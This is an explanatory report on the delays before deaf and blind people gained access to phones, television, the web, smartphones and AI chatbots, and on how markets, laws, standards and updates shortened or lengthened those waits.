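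The FCC's *Achieving 100% Wireless Handset Model Hearing Aid Compatibility* (2024) requires every model to work through the hearing aid's microphone without excessive buzz. It also requires 85% of models to work with a telecoil and the other 15% to connect by Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Some phones connect by Bluetooth only to certain hearing aids, so from December 2028 the link must follow an open standard, according to the FCC's *Small Entity Compliance Guide* (2025). In June 2026, *The Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Reminds Wireless Handset Manufacturers* confirmed the manufacturers' deadline. Nationwide phone companies have until June 2027 to stop offering incompatible models, and smaller ones until June 2028. Manufacturers will reach full compatibility 31 years after the petition and 38 years after Congress required it of wired phones.

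### Deaf users moved first

Digital networks compressed calls by discarding sound that isn't needed to understand speech, which distorted teletypewriter tones. Data lost in transmission garbled more letters. In 1996 the FCC ordered mobile companies to carry teletypewriter calls to 911 by October 1997. It then extended the deadline repeatedly, once granting waivers to more than 100 companies together because it had no time to read their requests. Engineers at Lucent found a solution in early 1999, and the industry met the final deadline in June 2002.

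Hardly anyone used the official solution, which required a new teletypewriter, at about $200, to plug into the phone. Deaf people had switched to interactive pagers, pocket devices with a small keyboard for sending and receiving messages. Many also bought the Sidekick, a phone with a full keyboard that T-Mobile began selling in 2002. Strauss writes that deaf customers had kept up with progress without the official solution.

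A pager suited deaf people better than a teletypewriter because it could reach anyone with an email address. Manufacturers had designed it for business travellers, so deaf people did not have to wait for a special version or a law. Some deaf people had already sent messages in the 1970s over Deafnet, an early computer network, but it did not change many deaf people's lives. Electronic messaging did so only after hearing people took it up and there were enough people to write to.

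No survey from those years compares deaf and hearing people's use of pagers, so the main evidence that deaf people were ahead is accounts like Strauss's. The claim is plausible because hearing people with mobile phones had much less need to type. Her evidence on phones is stronger. In a 1998 survey of 155 deaf people, only two had managed to buy a wireless device.

Video calls let deaf people sign instead of typing in English, which is a second language for many Americans who sign. In 2000 the FCC approved video relay, in which a deaf caller signs to an interpreter on camera and the interpreter speaks to the hearing person. Apple's FaceTime, which arrived with the iPhone 4 in 2010, let two people sign to each other directly over ordinary phones. FaceTime was a feature for everyone, and Apple's advertising for it included a couple signing.

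Deaf people still could not reach 911 by pager, and the companies dropped the work they had promised on text messages to emergency centres. In 2014 the FCC required mobile companies to deliver texts to any centre that asked for them, but the centres did not have to ask. Whether a deaf person could text for an ambulance therefore depended on the county.

Real-time text, which the FCC accepted in December 2016 as a replacement for teletypewriters on mobile networks, covers part of this need. It works like this:

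1. The caller dials an ordinary number and chooses a text call, or adds text to a voice call that has already started.
2. As the caller types, the phone sends the new characters about three times a second.
3. Each transmission repeats the characters from the previous ones, so losing one rarely loses a letter.
4. The other phone displays the characters as they arrive, and both people can type or speak at the same time.

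Real-time text sends a message while the user is still typing it. At 60 words a minute, or about six characters a second, each transmission carries roughly two characters. An emergency operator can read "he's not brea" before the caller finishes the word, whereas an ordinary text message arrives only after the caller sends it. By the end of 2017, the largest phone companies had to offer real-time text or continue supporting teletypewriters, and the software is part of ordinary smartphones.

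### Why a glass screen shut blind people out

A blind person could dial on an early mobile phone by feel, using the raised dot on the 5 key, but could not read the contact list or a text message. From the early 2000s, companies sold screen readers for some phones, mainly Nokia models. The best known, Talks and Mobile Speak, cost about $300 in the United States, in addition to the price of the phone. They read the menus aloud while the user pressed physical keys.

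The 2007 iPhone had almost no keys, and its screen felt the same everywhere. A blind person who touched the screen to find the clock might call someone by accident, because touching an item also activated it. Other companies could not sell a screen reader for the phone because Apple did not let one program read what another had put on the screen.

The iPhone 3GS, released in June 2009, came with VoiceOver, a screen reader that separates finding a button from pressing it:

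1. The user touches the screen or slides a finger over it, and the phone speaks the name of whatever is under the finger without activating it.
2. A swipe to the right moves to the next item and a swipe to the left to the previous one, so the user can go through the screen in order without knowing the layout.
3. A double tap anywhere on the screen activates the last item spoken. The user doesn't have to hit a small target.
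4. A swipe with three fingers scrolls the page.
5. Turning two fingers, as if twisting a dial, sets whether an up or down swipe moves by heading, word or letter.

Researchers at the University of Washington had tested a similar idea, Slide Rule, in 2008. Ten blind people completed tasks faster with it than with a phone that had buttons, but they made more mistakes. Like Windows screen readers, VoiceOver depends on developers' descriptions of the controls in their apps. Apple's standard buttons have descriptions automatically, but developers have to add them to custom buttons. If they don't, an app can be unusable even on an accessible phone.

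The first Android phones went on sale in 2008, and Google added a screen reader, TalkBack, in 2009. At first, users navigated with a trackball or arrow keys, so TalkBack was little help on phones that had only a touchscreen. Android 4.0, released in October 2011, could read aloud the item under the user's finger, and Android 4.1 added swipe gestures like Apple's in mid-2012.

| Phones | First sale | First screen reader | Usable by touch alone | Extra cost |
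|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia and similar, with keys | various | early 2000s | not applicable | about $300 |
| iPhone | 2007 | 2009 | 2009 | none |
| Android | 2008 | 2009 | 2011 to 2012 | none |

The lower price mattered as much as the short delay. In 2009 an iPhone 3GS cost $199 with a two-year contract, less than the add-on screen reader alone had cost. The monthly payments were substantial, but sighted customers paid the same.

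### What surveys of screen-reader users show

The non-profit WebAIM has asked screen-reader users about phones since 2009. Its *Screen Reader User Survey #2 Results* (2009) found that half used a screen reader on a mobile device. The share rose to two-thirds in *Screen Reader User Survey #3 Results*, 72% in *Screen Reader User Survey #4 Results*, and 82% in *WebAIM Screen Reader User Survey #5 Results* (Anderson, 2014). The first figure in the table is from survey #4, and the latest figure is from *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026).

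| Survey | Respondents using a mobile screen reader |
|---|---|
| January 2009 | 12% |
| October 2009 | 50% |
| December 2010 | about 67% |
| May 2012 | 72% |
| January 2014 | 82% |
| July and August 2026 | 91.8% |

A change in who answered probably explains much of the 38-point rise in mobile screen reader use between the first two surveys in 2009. VoiceOver arrived between those surveys, but it can't have caused a rise that large. In December 2010, more than a year later, Apple devices were the main mobile platform of only about 30% of mobile users. Another 65% used something other than Apple or Android, presumably mostly older phones with paid add-ons. If two-thirds of all respondents used a mobile screen reader, only about a fifth used one on an Apple device.

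WebAIM does not control its sample, and the people who answer are unusually skilled. In October 2009, 66% of those who called themselves advanced users had a mobile screen reader, compared with 3% of beginners, who made up under 5% of respondents. In 2026, 83% of respondents were blind, 58% called themselves advanced users and 54% lived in North America. The surveys show what experienced blind internet users do, but miss people who, for example, lost their sight at 75 and never learned to use a screen reader.

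The later trend is more reliable than the jump. Apple's share had reached 74% by about 2015 and was 73% in 2026. Phones have not replaced computers for this group. In 2026, 43% of respondents mostly used a screen reader on a computer, 8% mostly used one on a phone or tablet, and the rest used both about equally.

### Why Apple built it

The best-supported explanation is that Apple reused existing software. It had included its VoiceOver screen reader in Macs since 2005, and the iPhone's operating system grew out of the Mac's. Apple still had to invent the gestures, but it had a speech engine, a team and a way for programs to describe their buttons. It had also barred others from building a screen reader for the iPhone, so blind customers would have none unless Apple supplied it.

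Legal pressure may have helped bring a screen reader to the iPhone. In September 2008, nine months before the iPhone 3GS, Apple agreed with the Massachusetts attorney general and the National Federation of the Blind to make iTunes, its music and media program, work with screen readers. The agreement did not require a screen reader on the phone, but iPhone owners needed iTunes to set up their phones, and Apple could see that the phone might be the next target. No public record shows when work on the phone's screen reader began, so the agreement may have come too late to influence the decision to build it.

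Laws on phones themselves explain less. FCC rules had required manufacturers since 2000 to make phones accessible where this was "readily achievable", and federal agencies had been required since 2001 to buy accessible technology. Both requirements applied when Apple launched the iPhone without a screen reader in 2007 and when Microsoft launched Windows Phone 7 without one in 2010. Microsoft did not add one until 2014. It had far more government customers than Apple, so if purchasing rules had been decisive, it should have added a screen reader first.

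That leaves a large role for the company's own choice. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told shareholders in 2014 that when Apple worked on making devices accessible to blind people, "I don't consider the bloody ROI" (return on investment). Cook was speaking five years after the event and had a reputation to protect, but Microsoft's decision shows that a company under the same rules could choose differently.

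The communications law that Congress passed in October 2010 required companies to make messaging services and web browsers on phones accessible, with the browser rule taking effect in October 2013. The law came too late to have caused VoiceOver or the first TalkBack, but it probably made dropping access harder for manufacturers, and it may have hurried those that had not yet provided it.

### Who still lacks a smartphone

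In Pew's 2021 survey, 72% of disabled adults owned a smartphone, against 88% of other adults, a gap of 1.05 in log-odds. Ownership among all adults in Pew's surveys rose from 35% in 2011 to 85% in 2021, or about 0.24 a year in log-odds. At that rate, disabled people were roughly four and a half years behind, or more if growth had already slowed by 2021. Pew did not adjust these figures for age, and most of the disabled adults it surveyed were not blind, so the gap is weak evidence about screen readers. Income, age and difficulty with small buttons affect far more people than blindness does.

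The gap is harder to measure in poorer countries. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone companies, has surveyed disabled people in several countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It found that they trailed nondisabled people in nearly all of these countries, generally by more for smartphones and mobile internet than for basic phones. The GSMA reports the gap as the difference between the two groups' rates divided by the nondisabled rate. By this method, Pew's 16-point gap would be 18%. In a country where 20% of nondisabled people and 10% of disabled people have smartphones, the gap is 50% by the GSMA's method but only 10 points by Pew's, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared without conversion.

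The two-year wait for VoiceOver applied only to people who could buy an iPhone. Android reached far more people, but its accessibility improvements spread slowly. In mid-2013 about a third of Android devices in use still ran version 2.3, from 2010, which lacked the touch features that made TalkBack practical. Android's first built-in voices covered only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, so a blind person who spoke only Bengali or Swahili had a free screen reader that could not speak their language. Millions of others had basic phones with no screen reader.

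The 2026 WebAIM survey shows differences in wealth even among people skilled enough to answer it. Apple's share of mobile users was 84% in North America, 41% in Asia, and 34% in Africa and the Middle East. On computers, 73% of North Americans mainly used JAWS, a commercial screen reader, and 16% mainly used NVDA, which is free. In Africa and the Middle East, 14% mainly used JAWS and 83% NVDA. Only 88 people from that region answered, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

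Smartphones also only partly reduce the need for other equipment. The World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF estimated in their 2022 *Global Report on Assistive Technology* that more than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product, and that nearly a billion of them go without. In the countries surveyed, the share of people who had the products they needed ranged from 3% to 90%. These figures include spectacles and wheelchairs, so they do not measure access to phones, but they show how often people lack the equipment they would use with a phone. For example, a phone's compatibility with hearing aids does not help someone who has no hearing aid, and WHO estimated in 2021 that only 17% of people who could benefit from a hearing aid were using one.

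## What shortened or lengthened the delays

The wait for an accessible version fell from 88 years for the telephone to two for the iPhone. The table below compares the histories of the telephone and television for deaf Americans and of the web and the iPhone for blind Americans.

| | Telephone | Television | Web | iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public sale | 1876 (patent) | 1939 | 1991 | 2007 |
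| First accessible version | 1964 | 1972 | 1991 (text pages) | 2009 |
| General access | 1993 | 2006 | not reached | 2009 |
| Legal duty passed | 1990 | 1996 | 1998, federal agencies | 1996, where "readily achievable" |
| Duty in full force | 1993 | 2006 | 2001 | 2000 |
| Availability lag | 88 years | 33 years | none | 2 years |
| Years to reach half of the population | 70 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Relative lag | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
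| Latest use gap, all disabled adults | no comparable survey | no comparable survey | 10 points (2021) | 16 points, any smartphone (2021) |
| Parity | unknown | unknown | not reached | not reached |

The dates for reaching half of the population come from the US Census Bureau and Pew. The Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* puts telephones in 46.2% of households in 1945 and 51.4% in 1946, and televisions in 44.7% in 1953 and 55.7% in 1954. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) has smartphone ownership at 45% of adults in December 2012 and 51% in January 2013. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026), 52% of adults were already online in 2000, the first year Pew asked, so the web took nine years at most. The relative lags for the telephone and the iPhone work out like this:

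- Telephone: the availability lag is 1964 − 1876 = 88 years. The telephone reached half of households in 1946 − 1876 = 70 years. The relative lag is 88 / 70 = 1.26.
- iPhone: the availability lag is 2009 − 2007 = 2 years. Smartphones reached half of adults in 2013 − 2007 = 6 years. The relative lag is 2 / 6 = 0.33.

The wait became 44 times shorter, but the technology also spread 11.7 times faster (70 / 6). The wait relative to the speed of spread therefore became about 3.8 times shorter (44 / 11.7), so the general speed-up accounts for the larger part of the change. Television is an exception, because its wait was 55 years shorter than the telephone's but longer relative to how fast the technology spread.

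The iPhone's relative lag of 0.33 also depends on treating it as a new technology. According to PhoneArena's *U.S. smartphone adoption is faster than any other major technology shift*, smartphones took most of a decade to reach 10% of Americans, then went from 10% to 40% in two and a half years, so the six-year figure leaves out a slow start. Counting from the first American mobile network in 1983 changes the result more. When Pew first asked about mobile phones, in October 2002, 62% of adults had one, so mobile phones took at most 19 years to reach half of adults. VoiceOver came 26 years after 1983, which gives a relative lag of at least 1.4, no better than the telephone's. Using the paid screen readers of the early 2000s instead of VoiceOver would lower it to about 1.

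The web's delay of zero is misleading for a different reason, because blind people could read the early pages but could not read many of the later ones.

The use gaps cover disabled adults as a whole, most of whom are neither deaf nor blind. For web use, Pew Research Center (2021) found that 15% of disabled adults never went online, compared with 5% of other adults. A 2001 Harris survey, cited in the National Council on Disability's *Information Technology and Americans with Disabilities* (2005), found that 43% of people with vision or hearing impairments used the internet at home, compared with 35% of people with limited mobility and 54% of nondisabled adults. The groups with the best-known technical barriers were ahead of some other disabled people, which suggests that income and age explain much of the gap. The smartphone gap is also not adjusted for income or age, and it has probably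 narrowed since 2021, because ownership among all adults has risen from 85% to 91%. Smartphone ownership is only a basic measure of access, though. In the 2021 survey, 26% of disabled adults had home broadband, a smartphone, a computer and a tablet, compared with 44% of other adults.

### Why the market did not supply access

Strauss gives three reasons why competition failed disabled customers. Each disability group is a small market, its members tend to have low incomes, and they often have to buy expensive equipment before an ordinary product is any use to them. A company that looks only at its own sales will add a feature if

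n × m > F

where n is the number of extra customers the feature brings, m is the profit on each, and F is the cost of developing it. A small group keeps n low, and low incomes hold down m. Costly equipment reduces n again. A blind person who needed a $300 screen reader to use a $199 phone would have paid $499 for it, two and a half times the sighted customer's price.

In 1982 a House committee gave another reason, concluding that losing telephone access would cost society far more than providing it. If a deaf person gets a job because they can make calls, the employer and the taxpayer gain, but the company that sold the equipment gets none of that money.

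Companies' attitudes also affected the delays. Strauss recalls that telephone companies in the 1970s and 1980s called access a "social service" and put accessible products in a separate category that got less attention than their ordinary ones. The companies were therefore unlikely to find out how large the demand for accessible products was.

A feature also has to earn more than other work the same engineers could do. This may explain an episode in the National Council on Disability's *Over the Horizon* (2006). Mobile phones already had the hardware to read their menus aloud, but manufacturers did not offer this even as an option until someone complained to the FCC. One manufacturer then changed the software in a phone that had been on the market for more than a year. Customers could buy the talking version for $29.95 with a service plan, so the cost of the feature can't have been the main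 obstacle.

The reply to Strauss is that features for disabled people often appeal to a mass market. The council's 2005 paper lists the typewriter, the long-playing record, the scanner and the audiobook as inventions developed for blind people, and puts audiobook sales at $900 million in 2004. Captions help people learning English and travellers in noisy airports. A study that Microsoft commissioned in 2003 estimated that 60% of working-age Americans, or 101.4 million people, were likely to benefit from accessible technology. If the reply is right, companies have been underestimating n.

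The examples show that n can be much larger than the disabled market, but they are all successes, and the council itself calls many of these benefits unforeseen. A company deciding whether to pay F has to guess which features will spread, and the television industry guessed wrong about captions. Microsoft's 60% includes people with mild difficulties, who might like larger text but would not choose a product for it. Some features, such as telecoil compatibility in a handset, have little appeal beyond the people who need them. Markets have worked best for disabled people when something that everyone was already buying happened to suit them, as pagers suited deaf people.

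### What the law changed

Congress acted on the telephone, television and the web after the first accessible versions had appeared, 26 years after for the telephone and 24 for television. Access rules for phones already applied when Apple launched the iPhone without a screen reader. A legal duty therefore did not clearly produce the first accessible version in any of the four cases. The telephone's came from three people with hearing loss, television's from a public station with a federal grant, and the iPhone's from software that Apple already had. The law had more effect on who got access afterwards and what they paid.

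| | Invention | Price | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | no effect | state schemes cut the cost of equipment and calls | nationwide relay service from 1993 |
| Television | federal grants paid for much of it, but no duty required it | the chip replaced a decoder costing $160 or more | quotas filled the schedules by 2006 |
| Web | no effect | little effect | federal sites only, with little visible change elsewhere |
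| iPhone | unclear | no effect, since Apple included VoiceOver free | later law may have deterred companies from dropping it |

The telephone's 117-year general-access lag consisted of 88 years before the first accessible version, 26 more until Congress required access, and 3 until the requirement took full effect. For television, the same stages took 33, 24 and 10 years, or 67 in total. Deaf people waited about a quarter of a century for Congress to set a deadline, and companies then took a few years to comply. An earlier law might not have worked as well, since relay service needed plenty of teletypewriters in use, but Sweden's earlier relay service suggests that some of the American wait was avoidable.

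Disabled people's use of a technology can also grow without a legal duty to make it accessible. According to the 2005 paper, their internet use rose fivefold in the five years before the Harris survey, while other people's doubled. Based on the survey's figures, that is a rise from about 8% to 38% for disabled adults and from 27% to 54% for others. Federal web rules took effect only that June, as the survey was finishing, so falling prices and the usefulness of email are more likely causes.

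Where there was a law, enforcement affected the delays. *Over the Horizon* reports that companies' accessibility teams grew and shrank in direct proportion to actual or expected enforcement. Without enforcement, a company that spends money on access has to worry that its competitors are spending theirs on something else. The council preferred "pull" rules, which reward accessible products with sales, to "push" rules, which require companies to meet a standard. Massachusetts used a pull when it pressed Microsoft by threatening to stop buying Windows. Federal purchasing should have had the same effect on every supplier, but agencies rarely checked what they bought.

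### When a shared format had to come first

A shared technical format was necessary where different companies' products had to work together. Captions needed one because broadcasters sent the text and other companies' televisions displayed it. CBS's rival format had put people off buying decoders. When Congress required the caption chip in October 1990, manufacturers still needed to know how to display the text. The electronics industry's trade association had a draft standard by December, and it became the basis of the FCC's rule. Mobile phones and hearing aids likewise needed a common rating system before the FCC could set its 2003 deadlines.

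Deaf callers came to share a teletypewriter code by accident, because the discarded machines they received all used the same one. Any two users could therefore type to each other, which helped the network grow. But the shared code also limited them to 60 words a minute for decades after better codes existed.

Apple controlled the phone, the operating system and the screen reader, so VoiceOver needed no shared format. This is probably one reason the delay was short. Apple only had to persuade developers to label their buttons.

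Laws without testable standards did little, as the first version of Section 508 showed. The Access Board, the federal agency for accessibility standards, had issued testable rules by 2001, but agencies still bought inaccessible products. According to *Over the Horizon*, this happened because suppliers filled in a voluntary form that described how a product related to each rule but did not certify that it met any of them, and purchasing staff lacked both the time and the training to tell whether a form had been filled in carefully.

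The web has the most detailed standard of the four technologies but the weakest results, so a standard alone is not enough. *Reducing Barriers to Online Access for People with Disabilities* describes American internet accessibility policy as the most comprehensive in the world, but reports that developers fall short despite clear guidance.

### Who has to comply

A duty works differently depending on whom it binds.

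| Duty falls on | Example | What one decision covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment makers | caption chip, 1993 | every set of that model | nearly 20 million homes by mid-1994 |
| Service providers | relay service, 1993 | every customer on the network | nationwide at the deadline |
| Service providers | caption quotas, 2000 to 2006 | one programme | full coverage after six years of rising quotas |
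| Government buyers | Section 508, 2001 | one contract | uneven |
| Separate publishers | web rules | one website, until its next edit | nearly all popular home pages still fail |

A limited number of manufacturers sold about 20 million televisions a year in the United States. A regulator could check a sample of models, and each maker paid the design cost once. Relay service has running costs, but a telephone company can spread them over all its customers, as happened in New York for 12 cents a month. Captioning is harder because every new programme needs captions.

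Websites, like television channels, add new material all the time, but there are many millions of them, and most belong to organisations with no accessibility staff. Regulators cannot inspect them all. Lawson and colleagues report that the Justice Department had reached 175 settlements on accessible technology by February 2020, or about seven a year since 1996, when it began to hold that the Americans with Disabilities Act covers the web. Requiring the companies that make website builders and online shop software to prevent accessibility errors might achieve more, because a few kinds of error make up almost all of those that scans detect, and the software could block a button without a name from being published. No American law has tried this for the web, so its effect is unknown.

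### Exemptions and retrofits

Most access laws excuse organisations that would find compliance too costly. The Rehabilitation Act's limit is "undue hardship", which means significant difficulty or expense. An agency weighs the cost and type of the change against the organisation's budget, size and nature. Strauss notes that the same balancing decides whether a change is an undue burden under the Americans with Disabilities Act or "readily achievable" under the telephone rules. However, the undue burden test requires a company to act unless doing so is hard, while the "readily achievable" test requires it to act only if doing so is easy.

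Other rules use fixed numbers. The caption rules let a company stop spending at 2% of its revenue. For WSST, the small station that took in about $2,000 a day, the limit would have been $40 a day, enough for about two minutes of captions at the $1,250 an hour it expected to pay. WSST's revenue was low enough to exempt it anyway. A fixed number is predictable, and a spending cap requires more captions as they get cheaper. An exemption for a whole category, such as programmes shown between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., stays the same however cheap captions become.

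Exemptions based on cost can favor companies that ignored accessibility during design over those that considered it. If a regulator assesses the cost only after someone complains, the companies that ignored accessibility have a stronger claim to an exemption, because changing a finished product costs more.

Built-in access adds a small cost, b, to each of N products. An add-on costs a larger amount, r, for each of the n people who need it. Building access in is cheaper overall when bN < rn, or when the share of buyers who need the feature, n/N, is greater than b/r.

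| Feature | Built in, per product | Add-on, per user | Built-in is cheaper if the share of buyers needing it exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coil in a telephone handset | $0.50 | $30 | 1.7% |
| Caption decoder in a television | $5 | $160 | 3.1% |

About 9% of Americans had hearing loss around 1990, but many of them needed neither feature. The comparison also leaves out how hard some people found it to attach either add-on.

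Once a company has written software such as a screen reader, another copy costs almost nothing. Software also makes retrofits cheaper, as the talking phone showed. Manufacturers used to object that building access in ties products to today's technology, but that objection is weaker when an update can replace the feature. A cheap update helps only if one company controls the product, however, whereas website owners have to repair their pages one site at a time.

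Lawson and colleagues point out that American law still often requires websites to provide access on request instead of accessible design from the start. *Retrofitting Accessibility* (Wentz, Jaeger and Lazar, 2011) treats after-the-fact access as a form of legal inequality. A disabled customer has to find the barrier, complain and wait, then do the same on the next website.

### How people lose access they already had

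A single availability lag assumes that access, once it arrives, stays. It often has not.

| Change | Who lost access | Began | Access restored, at least in part | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent to sound films | deaf people | 1927 | 1959 | 32 |
| New telephone receivers | people with hearing aids | 1966 | 1988 | 22 |
| Text to graphical PCs | blind people | 1990 | 1997 | 7 |
| Analogue to digital mobile phones | people with hearing aids | mid-1990s | 2005 | about 10 |
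| Television to streaming | deaf people | 2007 | 2014 | 7 |
| Keys to touchscreens | blind people | 2007 | 2009 | 2 |

In several of these cases, the access was accidental. Silent films had printed cards because they had no sound, telephone receivers happened to leak a magnetic field, and early PCs stored letters as numbers to save memory. When engineers switched to better designs, they removed features they did not know anyone relied on. Disabled people had no contract or rule to cite, and usually found out about the change after the new product was on sale.

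*Over the Horizon* describes the same thing happening in 2006. Blind people who had used their stoves and washing machines for years were replacing them with models with digital displays, because shops sold nothing else. Websites were adding visual puzzles that kept out blind people as well as spam programs. Some e-book readers could read aloud, but publishers could switch the voice off, often because they had sold the audio rights to another company. The council also blamed the pace of change. By the time engineers had made analogue mobile phones accessible, phone companies were replacing them with digital ones.

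Its most serious warning was about telephone calls over the internet. The FCC treated these as an information service, and its access rules applied only to telecommunications. A family could move its phone service from the telephone company to the cable company, keep the same telephones and house wiring, and lose the protection of those rules. Teletypewriters often did not work on the new networks, and the companies running them had no duty to carry text conversations in another form. The FCC had already required internet phone companies that connected to the ordinary network to handle emergency calls and allow police surveillance, so it could extend old duties to new technology when it chose to. In June 2007, six months after the warning, it extended the access rules to these companies.

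Otherwise, the gap would have become very large. According to *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025*, landline ownership had fallen to 20% of American households by 2025, while 98% had mobile phones.

The council proposed defining duties by what a technology does. A rule could require text wherever a network carries voice, whatever the equipment. Such duties last longer but are harder to test, and the council also wanted standards precise enough for buyers to check products against. It proposed a general duty in law, with separate guidance on what is good enough, updated as technology changes. But the Justice Department worried that governments could not tell what a changing web standard required of them.

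### The limits of four cases

All four of these technologies got an accessible version, with an average availability lag of 31 years. A history of delays leaves out technologies that never got one, which makes the usual wait look shorter than it was. If six other technologies had never become accessible, more than half of the ten would have no end date, and it would be impossible to state the median wait. No one has counted how many such technologies there are.

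The cases are also mostly American, and the causes overlap. The FCC, Congress, the trade associations and a few campaigning organisations appear in all of them, and everything was speeding up at the same time. Three explanations and a time trend are too many to separate with four observations. The comparisons that hold something constant are more useful:

- Sweden and the United States had the same relay technology in the 1980s, but different arrangements for paying for it.
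- Most American networks supplied audio description when a rule required it and stopped when a court struck the rule down.
- Apple and Microsoft sold phones under the same American rules. Apple added a screen reader after two years, and Microsoft took four.

Only the audio-description case isolates the effect of a legal duty. Because it concerns a service added to existing equipment, it is weaker evidence about whether a duty would speed up the invention of something new.

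The dates also don't show what people lost while they waited. Strauss had a deaf client who was upset to hear that her medical tests were "negative", because she had never been able to follow the television programmes from which hearing people learn what the word means. Another client, a deaf student, had signed away his right to a lawyer without knowing he had that right.

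## How soon AI products became usable by disabled people

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a web page with a text box. Deaf people who read English could use it immediately because the whole exchange was in writing. Blind people could use it with effort. A blind reviewer on ChatGPT's App Store page called the website "doable" on a Windows computer but suited only to advanced screen-reader users. The reviewer had complained to OpenAI several times without result.

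The same reviewer found that the iPhone app solved nearly all of these problems. The app came out in May 2023, and iACast's *DiscoverCast* (2023) demonstrated it with VoiceOver on 19 May, so a blind person with an iPhone and ordinary skills waited less than six months. The website improved more slowly. In November 2024, Illinois State University's *Tips for Using Assistive Technology with ChatGPT* (2024) still warned that some buttons had no labels, though sending and reading messages worked.

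OpenAI's repairs for screen readers are difficult to date because its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention none in the product's first two years. The evidence comes mostly from users' posts. The notes do date other features that matter to disabled people. OpenAI began letting paying customers talk with ChatGPT and ask it about photographs on 25 September 2023, and extended speech to everyone else on 21 November.

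### Blind testers got image description first

Blind people could ask GPT-4 about photographs before the general public could. Be My Eyes, a free app that had connected blind people with sighted volunteers by video since 2015, announced an AI version on 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI released GPT-4. Be My Eyes was OpenAI's only partner for testing the model's image input, which other customers could not yet use. A user could photograph a fridge shelf, hear a description and ask a follow-up question.

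About 200 blind and low-vision people first tested Be My Eyes' image-description feature. By September, 16,000 were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day, according to OpenAI's safety document for the image model. Be My Eyes opened the feature to iPhone users generally that month, as ChatGPT's paying customers were getting image input.

As with the iPhone, the start was quick because most of the work was already done. OpenAI had built the image model for everyone, and Be My Eyes already had an app that blind people could operate. Its users also helped OpenAI by testing the model on thousands of real photographs.

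Other groups waited much longer for other AI products, as the history of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, illustrates.

| Product | Group | Public release | First accessible version | Availability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, typed | deaf people who read English | November 2022 | November 2022 | none |
| ChatGPT, typed | blind people without expert skills | November 2022 | May 2023 | 6 months |
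| GPT-4, questions about photographs | blind people | September 2023 | March 2023, for testers | 6 months early |
| Siri | blind people | 2011 | 2011 | none |
| Siri | deaf people who do not speak | 2011 | 2017, typed requests | 6 years |
| Siri, spoken | people with atypical speech | 2011 | 2024, a setting for atypical speech | 13 years |

An average of these lags would not match how long anyone actually waited. Counting from GPT-3 instead of ChatGPT adds about two years to the lags in the first two rows, but they are still far shorter than Siri's longest lag.

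### Replies that arrive in silence

These dates record when a group could first get through a conversation. Many chat pages still make a blind person search for each reply, because the text appears without the screen reader announcing it. The fault comes from the way chatbots deliver text:

1. A screen reader speaks whatever is at the user's position on the page. After sending a question, the user is still in the text box, and the reply appears somewhere else.
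2. To have new text spoken, a developer marks that part of the page as a live region. Willison (2025) explains the two settings: "assertive" has the screen reader speak a change immediately, and "polite" has it wait until the user is idle.
3. A chatbot's reply arrives a word or so at a time, so the live region may change many times a second.
4. If the developer has set the region to be read as a whole, each new word restarts the reading. If the screen reader is to speak only the new words, it may not keep up and may skip some.

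If a screen reader followed the whole-region setting literally, it would reread the entire reply each time a word was added. For a 500-word reply, it would have to speak 1 + 2 + … + 500 = 125,250 words, which would take nearly 12 hours at 180 words a minute. In practice, each update interrupts the last, and the user hears fragments. This account of the fourth step comes from a personal blog post, tianpan.co's *The Accessibility Gap in AI Interfaces Nobody Is Shipping Around* (2026), which cites no tests. But Anouk Radix, a blind programmer, describes the same repetition on Anthropic's claude.ai in a comment on a 2026 test, and wrote a script to stop it.

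The fix is simple. The documentation of MUI, a library of ready-made web components, describes a chat window that marks a reply as busy while it is arriving. Screen readers announce "Assistant is responding" and "Response complete" once each, from a separate hidden region. Part of this approach predates ChatGPT. In *patterns for accessible webchats* (2016), the British government's accessibility blog recommended live regions, parts of a page whose changes screen readers announce, for web chat. However, a human agent's messages arrive whole, which makes them easier to announce.

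*A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users* (2025) found that four chatbots handled this differently. Leporini, Buzzi, Della Penna and two other experts tested them with the screen reader JAWS. Three of the five evaluators were blind and two were sighted.

| Chatbot | Spoken while the reply was coming | Spoken when it was ready |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "ChatGPT is generating a response" | the whole reply |
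| Microsoft Copilot | nothing | the whole reply |
| Google Gemini | "Gemini is typing" | "Gemini has responded" |
| Perplexity | "Pending", some of the time | nothing |

Rereading a reply took many keystrokes in all four, and each had a "Copy" button that did not identify which reply it would copy. Yet Lighthouse, an automatic checker, gave every page an accessibility score above 90%. A checker that examines a page while it is static will miss faults that occur only while the page is changing.

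Later tests suggest little steady progress. In March 2026 a developer who writes as wiscer tested claude.ai with the screen reader NVDA for *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on claude.ai* (2026). NVDA did not announce when a reply had finished and could not read the list of keyboard shortcuts. *Screen Reader Experience Analysis on Gemini* (2026), by the same developer, reports that NVDA also gave no announcement on Gemini and skipped mathematical formulas entirely. Leporini and colleagues had heard an announcement from Gemini, so either Google had changed the page or the two screen readers treat it differently. The developer makes a browser extension that corrects such faults, and so has an interest in finding them.

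### Access that updates took away

Blind people have repeatedly lost access to ChatGPT after updates. In late 2023, a new version of the iPhone app made VoiceOver say "close menu" wherever the user touched the screen. In the forum thread *ChatGPT iOS app no longer accessible for blind users with latest update*, other users moved the complaint up the page until OpenAI staff replied that a fix was coming. Later posts confirm that the fix worked.

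In August 2024, an update to the ChatGPT iOS app left users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, unable to press the Send button. *iOS ChatGPT Accessibility Issue* describes one user who had relied on the app to choose clothes by colour and to read mail and menus. A later update fixed the button.

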